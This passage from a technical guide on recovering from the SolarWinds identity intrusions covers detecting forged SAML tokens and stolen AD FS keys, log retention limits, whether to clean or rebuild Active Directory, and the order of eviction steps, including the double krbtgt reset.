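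### Changes to federation settings and applications

Changes to an organisation's federated domains are uncommon, and CISA advises investigating all of them. Some will be legitimate, because companies add domains and AD FS replaces its certificate every year. The administrator named in the log may not have made the change, since an intruder could have forged a token in their name. Investigators should ask that administrator, over the secure channel, whether they made the change and why. Investigators also have to check the AD FS logs, because a trust added to AD FS itself won't appear in the cloud logs.

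New application credentials are harder to judge because there are more of them. Applications need new secrets and certificates as the old ones expire, so a large organisation may add credentials every week. CISA recommends putting all the changes on a timeline, looking for large batches and for dormant applications that have come back into use, and checking each application's permissions. The agency's *SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) adds that investigators should ask administrators whether each application should have credentials and, if so, what kind.

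The intruders made this search difficult. According to Weinert, they usually chose busy applications, such as mail archiving systems. They did not favour any one application, so knowing which they had used at one victim did not help the next. The calls usually came from rented servers that the intruders did not reuse between victims. CISA cautions that the logs may show a Microsoft address instead.

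Microsoft 365 can record which application opened which mailbox items, so investigators can start with a sensitive mailbox and look for applications that had no reason to open it. An entry doesn't prove that anyone read the message, because Microsoft 365 also creates entries when a program copies a mailbox in bulk.

### Reads of the protected key material

The matching test can detect a stolen key only after someone uses it. To detect the theft itself, investigators look for signs that someone copied the key. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking for exports of the signing certificate or its private key, and for reads of the value in Active Directory that decrypts the key. Only the account that runs AD FS should read that value, and only occasionally.

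A read by any account other than the AD FS account deserves immediate attention. A read by the AD FS account may look normal even when an intruder made it, because intruders commonly take over that account to get the key. Active Directory records these reads only if administrators have turned on auditing for the right part of the directory. An intruder may also get the key elsewhere, such as from a backup of the AD FS server. Mandiant's testers recovered a working key without touching the running AD FS service. Mathew treats records of access to key files on the server only as supporting evidence.

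Investigators also need to know who could have read the value, as a recent vulnerability shows. In July 2026 Microsoft released an update for CVE-2026-56155, a flaw in the permissions on the part of Active Directory that holds the value. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had already exploited the flaw. The update did not at first correct the permissions by default. Microsoft's *60-Day Reminder* (2026) told customers to review them during an audit period before automatic correction began with the October updates. Administrators can opt out of the correction, but Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* warns that this leaves the permissions insecure. An organisation that installed the July update and did nothing else could have remained exposed for another three months. Correcting the permissions also does not stop an intruder from using a key they have already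 copied.

### Sparrow and its successors

Searching for all these changes by hand is slow, so CISA released a free tool called Sparrow in the weeks after the disclosure. It searched a Microsoft 365 tenant for a narrow set of signs from the recent intrusions:

- changes to domains and federation settings
- new or altered credentials on applications and service principals
- applications, users or groups that had gained privileged roles
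- consent that users had given to applications
- permissions to read or change data through Microsoft Graph
- mailbox sign-ins through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool
- mail and files that a suspect application had opened
- sign-ins with an unusual SAML token

CISA recommended two other free tools alongside it. Hawk gathered sign-in data and network addresses for one user or the whole tenant. CrowdStrike's reporting tool examined permissions and email settings, with little overlap between the tools. *Azure AD workbook to help you assess Solorigate risk* (Weinert, 2020) introduced a page in Microsoft's administration portal that collected changes to application credentials and federation settings from the existing logs.

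Sparrow's check for unusual SAML tokens relied on one value in the audit log, 16457, which indicated how someone had built the token. The value was not conclusive, because outside guests could also produce it. According to CISA, the log stopped showing it after 31 October 2020, six weeks before the intrusion became public. From then on, investigators had to rely on how accounts behaved.

In March 2023 CISA released a broader tool, the Untitled Goose Tool, developed with Sandia National Laboratories. It exports logs and settings from Entra ID, Microsoft 365 and Microsoft's Azure cloud for analysts to examine. Like Sparrow, it can collect only records that still exist.

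### How far back the logs go

Suppose an intruder got in on 1 March 2020 and the organisation began its search when the campaign became public on 13 December, 287 days later. If it kept its logs for 90 days, its oldest record would date from 14 September, and it would have no logs from the first 197 days of the intrusion. The table gives the result for other retention periods.

| Logs kept for | Oldest surviving record | Days missing out of 287 |
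|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13 November | 257 |
| 90 days | 14 September | 197 |
| 180 days | 16 June | 107 |
| One year | Before the intruder arrived | 0 |

CISA reports that in 2020 Microsoft 365 kept audit logs for 90 days under standard licences and for up to a year under more expensive ones. Upgrading after an intrusion did not bring back old logs. Organisations could keep logs for longer by copying them to a separate system, but only if they had done so beforehand.

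Microsoft changed these terms after another intrusion. In 2023 Chinese intruders forged tokens with a signing key stolen from Microsoft and read US government email. A federal agency noticed because it was paying for detailed records of mailbox access. That July, Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers many of the logs it had sold only with premium licences, including those mailbox records. In the autumn it doubled standard retention to 180 days. In the example, an intruder who arrived in March would still have had 107 days without surviving records, down from 197.

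The new terms cover only Microsoft's audit logs. Token matching also needs the AD FS records for the same period, which are on the organisation's own servers. If the cloud logs go back 180 days and the AD FS logs go back 20, investigators can match only the last 20 days. They should copy all surviving logs to a safe place before analysing them, because they may lose another day of records for each day they wait.

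Intruders can also create gaps in the logs. CISA saw the SolarWinds intruders turn off audit logging on Windows systems and then turn it back on, so a log that covers the right dates may still lack records of what the intruders did. Investigators should look for changes to the audit settings and for unexplained gaps.

### What a clean search shows

How much a clean search proves depends on which of the intruders' three ways of keeping access it was looking for. An added trust or application credential works only while it remains in the settings, so a complete review of the live settings can find one that the intruder added in March, even if the log of the change has gone. If the review covers every trust and credential and their owners can account for each, this is good evidence that no such access remains. It doesn't rule out past access, because the intruder may have deleted a credential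 after using it.

Copying a signing key leaves no trace in the settings. If investigators can match every federated sign-in during the period to the identity provider's records, at every service that trusts the key, and can explain all the exceptions, they have good evidence that nobody used a forged token in that time. Few organisations will have records that complete. Even complete records can't rule out that the intruder copied the key and hasn't used it yet, or used it before the logs begin.

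The decision to replace the key should therefore not depend on finding a forged token. Mathew advises that if an intruder has gained full control of an AD FS server, the organisation must treat the key as compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing it even when the organisation only suspects that the server is compromised.

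## Choosing between cleaning the identity system and rebuilding it

An organisation that finds an intruder in its sign-on system has to decide how much of that system to keep. It can replace the signing key and undo the changes that investigators found, or it can discard the AD FS servers, the federation trust or the whole directory. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that evicting the most determined intruders can take anything from resetting every password to rebuilding Active Directory. CISA's orders to SolarWinds victims stopped short of requiring them to rebuild everything, although some of the press read its advice that way.

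### CISA's advice and its three categories of network

CISA added advice on this choice to its main alert on 6 January 2021. The advice applies if an intruder has compromised administrator-level credentials or if the organisation finds SAML abuse. In either case, fixing individual servers or accounts will probably not remove the intruder, so organisations should consider "the entire identity trust store as compromised". After a total identity compromise, "a full reconstitution of identity and trust services is required". Because the SolarWinds intruder was among the most capable, CISA added, "in many cases, a full rebuild of the environment is the safest action".

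CISA appears to use "identity trust store" to mean everything that determines whose identity the organisation accepts, including its accounts, signing keys, federation trusts and application credentials. It requires reconstitution after a total identity compromise, but says only that a full rebuild is the safest action in many cases, and doesn't explain how to recognise those cases.

The same alert sorts networks into three categories. A network here means all the computers that share a trust or any account credentials with Orion, so one network may cover a whole organisation.

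- **Category 1** networks never had the malicious Orion file, and their owners can confirm this from forensic evidence.
- **Category 2** networks had the file, but a forensic investigation found at most the backdoor's first contact with the intruders' internet domain. Their owners can rebuild Orion and go back to using it.
- **Category 3** networks show signs that the intruders went further, such as the backdoor contacting a second address. They also include networks where the backdoor suddenly stopped making contact before 14 December 2020 without the defenders having done anything.

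The advice on reconstitution mainly concerns Category 3. CISA gives SAML token abuse as an example of activity that rules out Category 2, and says recovery in Category 3 "may include comprehensively rebuilding the environment". But because the categories depend on Orion, the advice can also apply outside Category 3. If intruders guessed a password at an organisation that had never used Orion and then forged tokens, its network would be in Category 1 but would still need reconstitution.

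For most organisations this was only advice, but federal civilian agencies also had to obey CISA's emergency directive, *ED 21-01*. Its first version, issued on 13 December 2020, required agencies to remove the intruders' accounts and then rebuild every computer that Orion monitored, which on some networks could have been nearly every server. CISA withdrew this requirement on 6 January, the same day it added the sentence about a full rebuild to the alert. The new version required agencies with Category 3 networks to keep their Orion servers disconnected and to consult CISA before rebuilding them.

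After these changes, the directive asked organisations with no sign of further intrusion to rebuild only the Orion servers and reset the accounts Orion had used. SC Media's *CISA discovers token abuse around SolarWinds hack, calls for full rebuild* incorrectly reported that even these organisations would have to rebuild their whole network before using Orion again.

### What reconstitution meant in practice

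CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, made public on 14 May 2021, gives detailed instructions for Category 3 networks. It does not require agencies to build a new directory. Agencies had to reimage (wipe and reinstall the software on) computers that the intruder had altered. If the intruder had read data on a computer but there was no sign of alteration, the agency might be able to leave it as it was.

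To regain control of Active Directory and AD FS, agencies had to give administrators dedicated workstations, separate accounts for different tasks and no more privileges than they needed. They also had to reset all Active Directory account passwords, review their federation trusts and revoke any that were unauthorised or unnecessary. CISA expected this work to keep an agency's network off the internet for three to five days.

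Reconstitution in this sense means replacing or checking everything that grants access, while keeping the existing directory if necessary. An agency that followed the guidance would replace its passwords and review its trusts, but its domain controllers might still hold the database that the intruder had been able to edit.

CISA does not explain why it did not order new directories, but time may be one reason. The directive gave agencies from 22 April to 16 July 2021, or 90 days from any later discovery, and few large organisations could build and move to a new directory that quickly. CISA also described its requirements as a minimum. Agencies could depart from the instructions if they documented and justified doing so, and afterwards they had to report the remaining risk to their own leaders and to CISA.

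Kristen Smith's *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives* reported in January 2026 that CISA had closed the directive. According to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, CISA decided that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. Its advice remains useful, but organisations now have to judge for themselves how much of the identity system to rebuild.

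### Four options, from a new key to a new directory

| Option | Assurance gained | Disruption | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the key on the existing AD FS servers | Services stop accepting tokens signed with the stolen key | Users sign in again, and administrators update services that don't fetch the new key themselves | The intruder can copy the new key |
| Replace the AD FS servers | Malware and altered files on the old servers are gone too | Administrators reconnect every relying service | The intruder still controls Active Directory, or administrators copy a false trust to the new servers |
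| Cut the trust and manage users in the cloud | Entra ID stops accepting tokens from the organisation's own servers | Employees sign in differently, and some applications need new connections | The intruder already has access in the cloud |
| Build a new directory | Hidden changes stay behind in the old directory | Several days to more than a year of migration | Administrators bring altered accounts across, or make the new directory trust the old one |

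Microsoft recommends replacing the key on existing servers only after the organisation has regained control of them and blocked the intruder's access to the key. Otherwise the intruder can copy the new one. This option is best when the key may have leaked without the intruder controlling any live system, for example from a lost backup. It also takes little enough work to use on suspicion alone.

An organisation that no longer trusts its AD FS servers can build new ones from clean systems, but the new servers will still depend on Active Directory. An intruder who controls a domain controller can therefore become an administrator of a new server and take its token-signing key. Replacing the AD FS servers is enough only if there is good evidence that the intruder got no further than AD FS. Administrators should also recreate the federation trusts from a checked list, because restoring the old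 configuration could restore a trust that the intruder added.

Microsoft calls cutting the federation trust the "highest assurance" approach for an organisation that has lost control of that trust or its signing key. Users then sign in directly to Entra ID while the organisation repairs its own servers. Microsoft has a commercial interest in moving customers to its cloud, but CISA, which does not, also recommends avoiding federation whenever possible.

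An intruder who controls Active Directory can still reach cloud services after federation ends if Active Directory supplies the accounts. With password hash synchronisation, for example, the intruder can change an employee's password in Active Directory, wait for the change to reach Entra ID and sign in. CISA therefore says that organisations moving to Entra ID should have their users "mastered" there, meaning that the cloud account is the original and not a copy. Administrators also have to move any third-party services that trust AD FS directly, and remove any credentials the intruder added to cloud applications. The organisation's office computers and file servers still depend on Active Directory.

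Building a new directory is the most drastic of the four options. Active Directory groups accounts and computers into domains, and one or more domains make up a forest. An administrator of one domain can often gain control of the others, so the security boundary is the forest. An organisation that wants to leave the intruder's changes behind therefore needs a new forest.

Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* advises against copying accounts or groups into the new forest if the intruder may have altered them. One danger is the SID history attribute, which lets a migrated user keep access granted under an old identity. An intruder could use it to give an ordinary account hidden administrator rights, and a standard migration would carry those rights into the new forest. Microsoft suggests creating new accounts and matching them to the old ones. It also suggests installing new servers and moving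 only the data from the old ones. The old forest may trust the new one during the migration, but never the reverse.

Estimates of the time needed vary widely. In *Critical Confusion*, published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Brown expects migration to take several days for a simple domain and several weeks or longer for a large one. *Managing the Remediation*, by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says that long-term reconstruction after a destructive attack takes months and often more than a year. That estimate covers rebuilding all of an organisation's systems, a larger job than moving to a new directory. The organisation still has to clean up the cloud separately.

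### The case for rebuilding

The main argument for a rebuild is that an organisation can undo only the changes it knows about. Microsoft states that once an intruder has had privileged access to a domain controller, the directory can never be fully trustworthy again unless the organisation has a record of every change or a known good backup. Reinstalling the domain controllers doesn't remove the intruder's changes, because all the controllers hold copies of the same database and a newly installed one receives those changes from the others.

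Few organisations have either the record or the backup. The intruder could have altered the logs, and SpecterOps' *DPAPI Backup Key Compromise Pt. 1* (2025) points out that someone with full control of a domain also controls its security monitoring. A good backup has to be older than the intrusion. In the earlier example, where the intruder arrived on 1 March, the backup would be more than nine months old when the search began, and restoring it would lose every legitimate change made since.

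If an intruder left five hidden changes in a directory, and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they have about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of finding all five and a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one. With a 99 per cent chance of finding each change, the risk of missing one or more falls to about 5 per cent. In a real investigation, nobody knows how many changes there are or how likely investigators are to find them.

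Microsoft recommends outright that an organization build a new domain in one situation, when intruders have stolen the DPAPI backup keys. DPAPI is the part of Windows that encrypts saved passwords, browser cookies and other secrets on employees' computers. According to Microsoft's *DPAPI backup keys on Active Directory domain controllers*, a domain generates its backup keys once, when it is created, and anyone who has them can decrypt any user's protected data, even after a password change. Microsoft has no supported way to replace the keys. SpecterOps adds that replacing them unofficially would protect only new data, because the stolen keys would still decrypt older data.

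Brown argues that after a skilled intruder has broken into a domain controller, it may be prudent to assume that they took these keys. The keys are in the same database as the passwords, and common intrusion tools collect both. *Total Identity Compromise*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (matthewzorich, 2023), reports that intruders had taken full control of Active Directory in most of the cases the company's incident responders handled. By Brown's reasoning, most of those customers would have needed a new domain.

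The backup keys are less useful to an evicted intruder than this suggests, because they decrypt only data that the intruder also has and don't on their own provide a way back into the network. The intruder may have copied such data before leaving, so the organisation should change any passwords and keys it contained. Any later theft of protected data would also be more serious than usual. Even so, SpecterOps considers the time the intruder spent with administrator rights the strongest reason for a new domain.

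### Objections to rebuilding

Microsoft also makes the strongest case against a complete rebuild. It calls a compromise of this depth "effectively irreparable", but says in the same document that flattening and rebuilding every compromised system is not feasible. Rebuilding is harder in older, larger and more complex organisations. SpecterOps, under the subtitle "Some Forests Must Burn", also concedes that larger organisations may be unable to follow its recommendation.

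In its advice on the SolarWinds intrusions, Microsoft says an organisation can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete, but only with a significant impact on its business. Most organisations, in its experience, instead remediate according to what they found. Microsoft doesn't report how many of them the intruder returned to, so we cannot tell how well this worked. It also warns that any missed method of access could let the intruder back in.

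*Surviving an Active Directory compromise* (2023), by the incident-response consultancy Wavestone, warns that a badly executed rebuild may worsen the disruption or introduce a new threat. Tired staff working quickly may give a new account too many privileges, or connect the old and new directories in the wrong direction. Recreating the original design also brings back the weakness that let the intruder in. At a SolarWinds victim, that weakness might be a monitoring product with administrator rights across the network.

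An organisation that decides to build a new directory still has to evict the intruder from the old one first. If the new directory takes six months to build, employees will go on using the old one for those six months.

### Cleaning a copy of the directory

ANSSI's *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0* recommends a course between CISA's eviction guidance and building a new forest. The organisation reinstalls every domain controller and all other Tier 0 machines, whether or not investigators found signs of tampering. Administrators copy the Active Directory database to a temporary "pivot" controller on an isolated network and clean it there. Newly installed controllers then take their data from the pivot and never connect to the old ones. Investigators watch the traffic during each copy and compare the pivot before and after.

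Replacing the domain controllers gives the organisation clean machines and lets it keep its accounts. If it has several domains in one forest, it must replace the controllers in all of them at the same time, or an intruder in one domain could retake the others. It could avoid an interruption by replacing the controllers one at a time, but the intruder might then compromise each new one as it is added.

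Cleaning still relies on finding the intruder's changes. ANSSI says its measures cover only the routes to control that attackers most commonly use, and that some attacks may need more. An unusual change could therefore survive the pivot. ANSSI says its most thorough plan gives "a good degree of confidence" in Tier 0, probably as much as anyone can promise without starting from an empty directory.

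Microsoft suggests another compromise, which is to build a small new forest for the most important people and systems. The organisation might begin with its administrators and most sensitive data, then move everything else later or leave it in the old forest. The old forest may still contain hidden changes, but an intruder who returned to it would find less worth taking. This is often the most realistic way for a large organisation to rebuild, because it can get the main benefit without waiting for every old application to move.

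### Criteria for the decision

The choice depends mainly on how far the intruder got and how much of the intrusion the records cover. If investigators can't tell how far the intruder got, they should assume the worse case. Similarly, CISA tells agencies to proceed as if the intruder had the most powerful credentials on an Orion server unless they can confirm that all credential activity was harmless.

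| What the investigation found | Reasonable minimum response |
|---|---|
| The key may have leaked, but good records show no intruder on AD FS or a domain controller | Replace the key |
| The intruder controlled an AD FS server, and good records show they did not control Active Directory | Replace the AD FS servers and the key, or cut the trust |
| The intruder controlled Active Directory, and protected logs cover the whole intrusion | Cut the trust if possible, reinstall the domain controllers and other Tier 0 machines, and clean the directory |
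| The intruder controlled Active Directory, and the logs have gaps or the intruder could have altered them | Do the same, then move the most sensitive users and systems to a new forest |
| The intruder took the DPAPI backup keys | Clean up, change the exposed secrets and plan a move to a new domain |
| The intruder had administrator rights in the cloud | Review every trust, administrator and application credential there, in addition to any response above |

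These are minimum responses, and an organisation may have reason to do more. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) told leaders to weigh the long-term risk of leaving the intruder in place against the cost and complexity of eviction. Suppose a new directory would cost €10 million more than a clean-up, and the intruder's return would cost €40 million. The new directory pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of a return by more than 25 percentage points. It would have to bring the 41 per cent risk in the earlier example below 16 per cent, and it could not pay for itself if the risk were only 5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of a return, which is hard to put in euros when the intruder is a foreign intelligence service and the loss is secret information.

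Sometimes an organisation can't do even the minimum at first. ANSSI's *The Keys to Decision-Making* includes a plan that restores only vital services as fast as possible, without reinstalling the domain controllers. The plan costs little at first, but the attack is likely to recur, and ANSSI expects the repeated repairs to make it very expensive overall. ANSSI illustrates this with sketched cost curves but gives no data for them. It reserves the plan for extreme urgency, such as a threat to lives or to the organisation's survival.

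Leaders should also agree beforehand on what would make them change course. ANSSI warns that changing the main objectives partway through has a "catastrophic impact" on how the work is organised, but investigators often discover more as they go. For example, an organisation that starts by replacing its AD FS servers could decide in advance to switch to the wider clean-up if it finds evidence of an intruder on any domain controller.

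In the same example, an organisation with 90 days of logs had no record of the first 197 days. If the intruder had controlled a domain controller, nobody could list the changes made in that time. The organisation should cut the trust and clean the old directory first, because that can begin within days. It should then build a small new forest and move its administrators there before anyone else, since their accounts would give a returning intruder the most access.

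## Carrying out the eviction in the right order

Whatever an organisation decides to rebuild, it has to remove the intruder from systems that its employees still use. The order of the work matters because an intruder who controls a system can copy a new password or key as soon as somebody creates it there. When CISA released a tool for planning evictions in July 2025, MeriTalk, a US government technology news site, quoted Jermaine Roebuck, its associate director for threat hunting at CISA, as saying that organisations had struggled over the years both to identify the right steps and to put them in the correct order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a web application and a database of countermeasures that together produce a plan to fit the intruder's techniques.

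Preparation can take days or weeks, but ANSSI recommends switching to a clean core of identity systems within a few hours to give the intruder less time to adapt. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* warns that fixing each problem as it turns up may alert the intruder, who could then change techniques or add more ways back in.

### CISA's sequence

CISA tells organisations to complete its eviction steps fully and in the order listed. It rarely explains why a step comes where it does, but most of the order follows from which systems depend on others.

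1. Disconnect the network from the internet. The intruder can then no longer control malware inside it or collect new passwords. An organisation may disconnect only the compromised systems if it can identify all of them with certainty, but an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user.
2. Reset krbtgt, the account whose key protects Active Directory's own sign-in tickets, and then reset it again. This comes early because it involves a long wait, and because anyone with the old key could make themselves an administrator and undo the later steps.
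3. Remove the malware and backdoors that investigators have found. Staff can do this during the wait.
4. Check the software on routers and other network devices that Orion managed, reload it if possible and restart them. Restarting them sooner could interrupt the krbtgt resets.
5. Remove any MFA registration that nobody can account for. Otherwise an intruder who learned a new password could approve the sign-in on their own device.
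6. Wipe and reinstall the computers that the intruder altered. If this came after the password changes, malware on those computers could capture the new passwords.
7. Regain control of Active Directory and AD FS with dedicated administrator workstations, separate administrator accounts and a different local administrator password on each computer.
8. Change all the secrets, including those of service accounts, employees and network devices. Employees who sign in with smart cards need this too, because Active Directory still stores a password hash for them that an intruder can use.
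9. Separate the cloud from the on-premises network and clean it. This includes reviewing trusts and applications, isolating the cloud administrators and then revoking all Microsoft 365 tokens.
10. Clear stored DNS addresses and restart every server and workstation. Computers have their own Active Directory passwords, which they normally change every 30 days, so CISA shortens this to two or three days during the eviction. The restart comes late because it removes malware that exists only in memory, and any malware that remained on disk could simply start again.
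11. Verify that staff have finished every task on every system, and keep unfinished computers off the network.

### Why krbtgt needs two resets

Active Directory's sign-in tickets are separate from SAML tokens. When an employee signs in to an office computer, a domain controller issues a ticket, which the computer uses to access file servers and other internal services. The domain controller encrypts this ticket with a key derived from the krbtgt password. Anyone who steals the key can forge tickets for any user (the "golden ticket" attack). Active Directory doesn't change this password automatically, so ANSSI warns that a key taken from an old copy of the directory may still work years later.

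Active Directory remembers the two most recent krbtgt passwords and accepts tickets made with either. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, explain what this means for a stolen key, here called key A:

| Stage | Keys that domain controllers accept | Ticket forged with key A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the resets | A and its predecessor | Works |
| After the first reset | B and A | Works |
| After the second reset | C and B | Fails |

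Remembering the previous password lets people who signed in just before a reset keep working until their tickets expire. Tickets last up to ten hours by default, so Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a ten-hour wait between the resets. If the first reset is at 20:00, a ticket issued at 19:59 expires at 05:59, so a second reset after 06:00 will not interrupt anyone using a ticket made with key A. An organisation that has lengthened its ticket lifetime to 24 hours has to wait more than 24 hours.

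The interval also gives the first new password time to reach every domain controller. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) tells administrators to check beforehand that the controllers are copying changes to each other properly. It warns of problems in domains that have never changed the krbtgt password, because the account may still use outdated encryption. Shaikh and Garg add that a controller that misses the resets may lose the trust of the others, and that some non-Windows computers can't get new tickets until their old ones expire.

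Some organisations have more than one krbtgt account. Read-only domain controllers, which hold a limited copy of the directory, have their own. Another account, krbtgt_AzureAD, holds the key for tickets that Entra ID issues for on-premises systems. CISA's 2021 sequence doesn't mention either of these types.

The stolen key keeps working during the ten-hour wait between resets. Shaikh and Garg say that the wait reduces disruption but may not add any security, so it is important to disconnect the network first. They also describe doing the resets after all back doors are closed, whereas CISA allows staff to remove malware between the first reset and the second. CISA's order saves time, but malware on a domain controller could copy key B after the first reset, and the controllers still accept key B after the second. If investigators later find that a controller was compromised during the resets,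 the organisation should rebuild it and reset krbtgt twice more.

### A new signing key on a server the intruder controls

Replacing the token-signing key also fails if the intruder still has administrator rights on the AD FS server. Suppose an administrator creates a new key on that server. AD FS must be able to use the key, so the intruder can copy it the same way as the old one. After the administrator updates every relying service to accept only the new key, the intruder forges tokens with it. The organisation has gone through the disruption of a replacement and is no safer, and its investigators may stop looking for forged tokens.

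Cleaning the AD FS server isn't enough if the intruder can retake it through Active Directory. The krbtgt key or a password captured on an administrator's laptop can make the intruder a domain administrator again. The work therefore has to start with the systems that everything else depends on:

| Change | How the intruder could defeat it | What to secure first |
|---|---|---|
| New administrator passwords | Capture them where the administrator types them | Administrator workstations |
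| New krbtgt and other Active Directory passwords | Copy them from a domain controller | Domain controllers |
| New token-signing key | Copy it through AD FS or Active Directory | Active Directory and the AD FS servers |
| Clean-up of cloud accounts and applications | Sign in with a forged token and add new credentials | Signing key and federation trusts |
| Revocation of refresh tokens | Sign in again and receive new ones | Every other way of signing in |

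### How Mandiant's plan differs

Mandiant also advises organisations to regain control of the on-premises network first, because it holds the secrets that intruders use to attack the cloud, and then to change the secrets in Microsoft 365. Like CISA, Mandiant recommends resetting krbtgt twice before changing most other passwords, and it recommends revoking refresh tokens after removing false trusts and application credentials.

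The two plans differ most at the start. CISA's plan is to disconnect the network for three to five days. Mandiant suggests blocking the intruder's connections, removing backdoors and cancelling the intruder's MFA registrations. This is much less disruptive, but it leaves open any channel that investigators have not found. Against an intruder as careful as the SVR, disconnection is the safer choice for an organisation that can work without its network for that long. However, Mandiant removes the backdoors before it resets krbtgt, which avoids the weakness in CISA's order.

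Mandiant is also more specific about the sign-on system. After changing the Active Directory passwords, it replaces the token-signing key twice, along with the key that AD FS uses to decrypt tokens. CISA doesn't include the signing key in its list of secrets to change, but it refers readers to Mandiant's white paper for securing single sign-on. Mandiant also lists the accounts that synchronise Active Directory with Entra ID, which are easy to overlook. An organisation that follows CISA's sequence but keeps AD FS should also deal with these keys and accounts before it starts on the cloud.

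### When to start in the cloud

Disconnecting the office network does not stop an intruder who signs in to Microsoft 365 from elsewhere. If the organisation follows CISA's order, a forged token or an added application credential may keep working for days after the intruder notices the disconnection.

*Octo Tempest* (rpeckham, 2024), a recovery playbook from Microsoft's incident responders, starts in the cloud instead. Octo Tempest is a criminal group that gets in through deception and intimidation, adds false federation trusts and spreads ransomware, so its victims have little time. The responders prepare emergency accounts and then change the organisation's domain from "federated" to "managed". Entra ID then checks passwords itself, and the intruder can't create more tokens for that domain. They also review applications and create new cloud administrator accounts before turning to Active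 Directory.

This order can work because the cloud no longer relies on the signing key once the organisation cuts the federation trust. But the organisation still has to stop a compromised directory from sending new passwords to the cloud, and other companies' services that trust the stolen key remain exposed until they reject it. CISA tells organisations to record which attribute links each Active Directory account to its cloud account, because they will need it to restore the connection.

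An organisation that can manage its users in the cloud should probably cut the federation trust and its internet connection in the same hour, even if the intruder is a spy with no interest in ransomware. If it depends on federation, it has to follow the order that CISA and Mandiant recommend and limit the intruder's access to the cloud in the meantime.

### Clean workstations and emergency accounts

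An eviction can also fail if responders work from compromised computers. matthewzorich reports that administrators who sign in to ordinary computers may leave behind credentials that intruders can collect. If an administrator resets every password from a compromised laptop, the intruder may capture that administrator's own credentials. Microsoft's recovery guide therefore requires responders to take every action from a trusted device built from a clean source.

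Some administrator workstations need to be ready before the disconnection, because administrators will use them for the first krbtgt reset. CISA introduces administrator workstations after the krbtgt resets in its eviction phase, although it also mentions them in its preparation phase. ANSSI says they should have encrypted disks and no access to the internet or email. The cloud work needs a few separate clean machines with their own internet connection.

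Responders also have to secure the tools that control Tier 0 machines. ANSSI includes antivirus consoles and the systems that run virtual domain controllers, and rpeckham includes the software that installs updates on them. An intruder who keeps control of an antivirus console may be able to run programs on a newly cleaned domain controller.

Resetting passwords and tightening sign-in rules can lock out the responders, so they need emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts:

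- In the cloud, rpeckham recommends one or two administrator accounts that conditional access policies do not cover, with their passwords stored offline if possible. These should exist only in the cloud, so that they work without AD FS. A forged token normally can't impersonate them either, because they have no ImmutableID.
- In Active Directory, the built-in Administrator account is exempt from some security policies. ANSSI recommends testing its password and keeping it in a vault that staff can open even if they lose control of the directory.
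- Each domain controller has a recovery account, called the Directory Services Restore Mode account, that gives emergency access to that machine.

The intruder may already know these passwords, so administrators should change them from a clean workstation and watch for any unexpected use.

### A sample schedule for 5,000 users

The following illustrative schedule assumes an organisation with 5,000 users, one Active Directory domain and one cloud tenant. Investigators found the intruder on the AD FS servers but have good evidence that the domain controllers are clean, so the organisation is keeping its directory. Because the organisation depends on federation, it follows CISA's order. Staff have already built the clean workstations and tested the emergency accounts.

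| Time | Main work | In parallel | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00–20:00 (hours 0–2) | Disconnect from the internet and limit cloud administrators to the response team's network addresses | Check copying between domain controllers | Web access, remote access and new cloud sign-ins through AD FS |
| Friday 20:00 to Saturday 08:00 (hours 2–14) | Reset krbtgt and wait 12 hours | Remove known malware | Servers under repair |
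| Saturday 08:00–12:00 (hours 14–18) | Reset krbtgt again and let the change reach every domain controller | Finish removing malware | Some non-Windows systems |
| Saturday 12:00 to Sunday 12:00 (hours 18–42) | Check network devices, remove suspicious MFA registrations and rebuild the AD FS servers | Reinstall other altered computers | Parts of the office network, for short periods |
| Sunday 12:00–20:00 (hours 42–50) | Create new administrator accounts and disable the old ones | Test the rebuilt servers | Tools that use old administrator accounts |
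| Sunday 20:00 to Monday 12:00 (hours 50–66) | Change the passwords of service accounts, then those of employees | Repair applications that fail | Programs with stored passwords, and employees without their new password |
| Monday 12:00 to Tuesday 12:00 (hours 66–90) | Replace the signing key, remove false trusts and application credentials, and revoke tokens | Give employees their new passwords | All Microsoft 365 sessions |
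| Tuesday 12:00–18:00 (hours 90–96) | Restart all computers and verify the work | Isolate missing laptops | Everything, briefly |

This takes four days, which is in the middle of CISA's range. If the intruder had controlled a domain controller, the organisation would need more time to reinstall all the controllers and repeat the krbtgt resets.

On Friday evening, the address rule blocks forged administrator sign-ins from other addresses but doesn't stop the intruder from using an application's credentials or signing in as an ordinary employee. The organisation should disable any application it knows to be compromised at hour 0, even if this interrupts a useful service. Employees' phones may still receive email until Monday, because they can use refresh tokens to renew their access without contacting AD FS.

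In rpeckham's plan, responders deal with old administrator accounts on Sunday afternoon. They remove every account from the privileged groups except the one they are using. They reset each removed account's password twice and disable the account, then create new accounts for the few people who need them.

A script can reset 5,000 employee passwords quickly, but helpdesk staff have to check each person's identity before giving them the new one, because the intruder could phone and ask for a password. One method rpeckham suggests is a video call in which the employee shows a work badge. At five minutes each, 5,000 checks take about 417 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of 25 staff. Resetting one department at a time would spread the work out, but the other departments' old passwords would remain valid for longer.

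The schedule also needs enough people to work in shifts. ANSSI warns that teams cannot sustain an exceptional pace, and CISA encourages agencies to bring in outside help if they need it.

### Missing laptops and forgotten accounts

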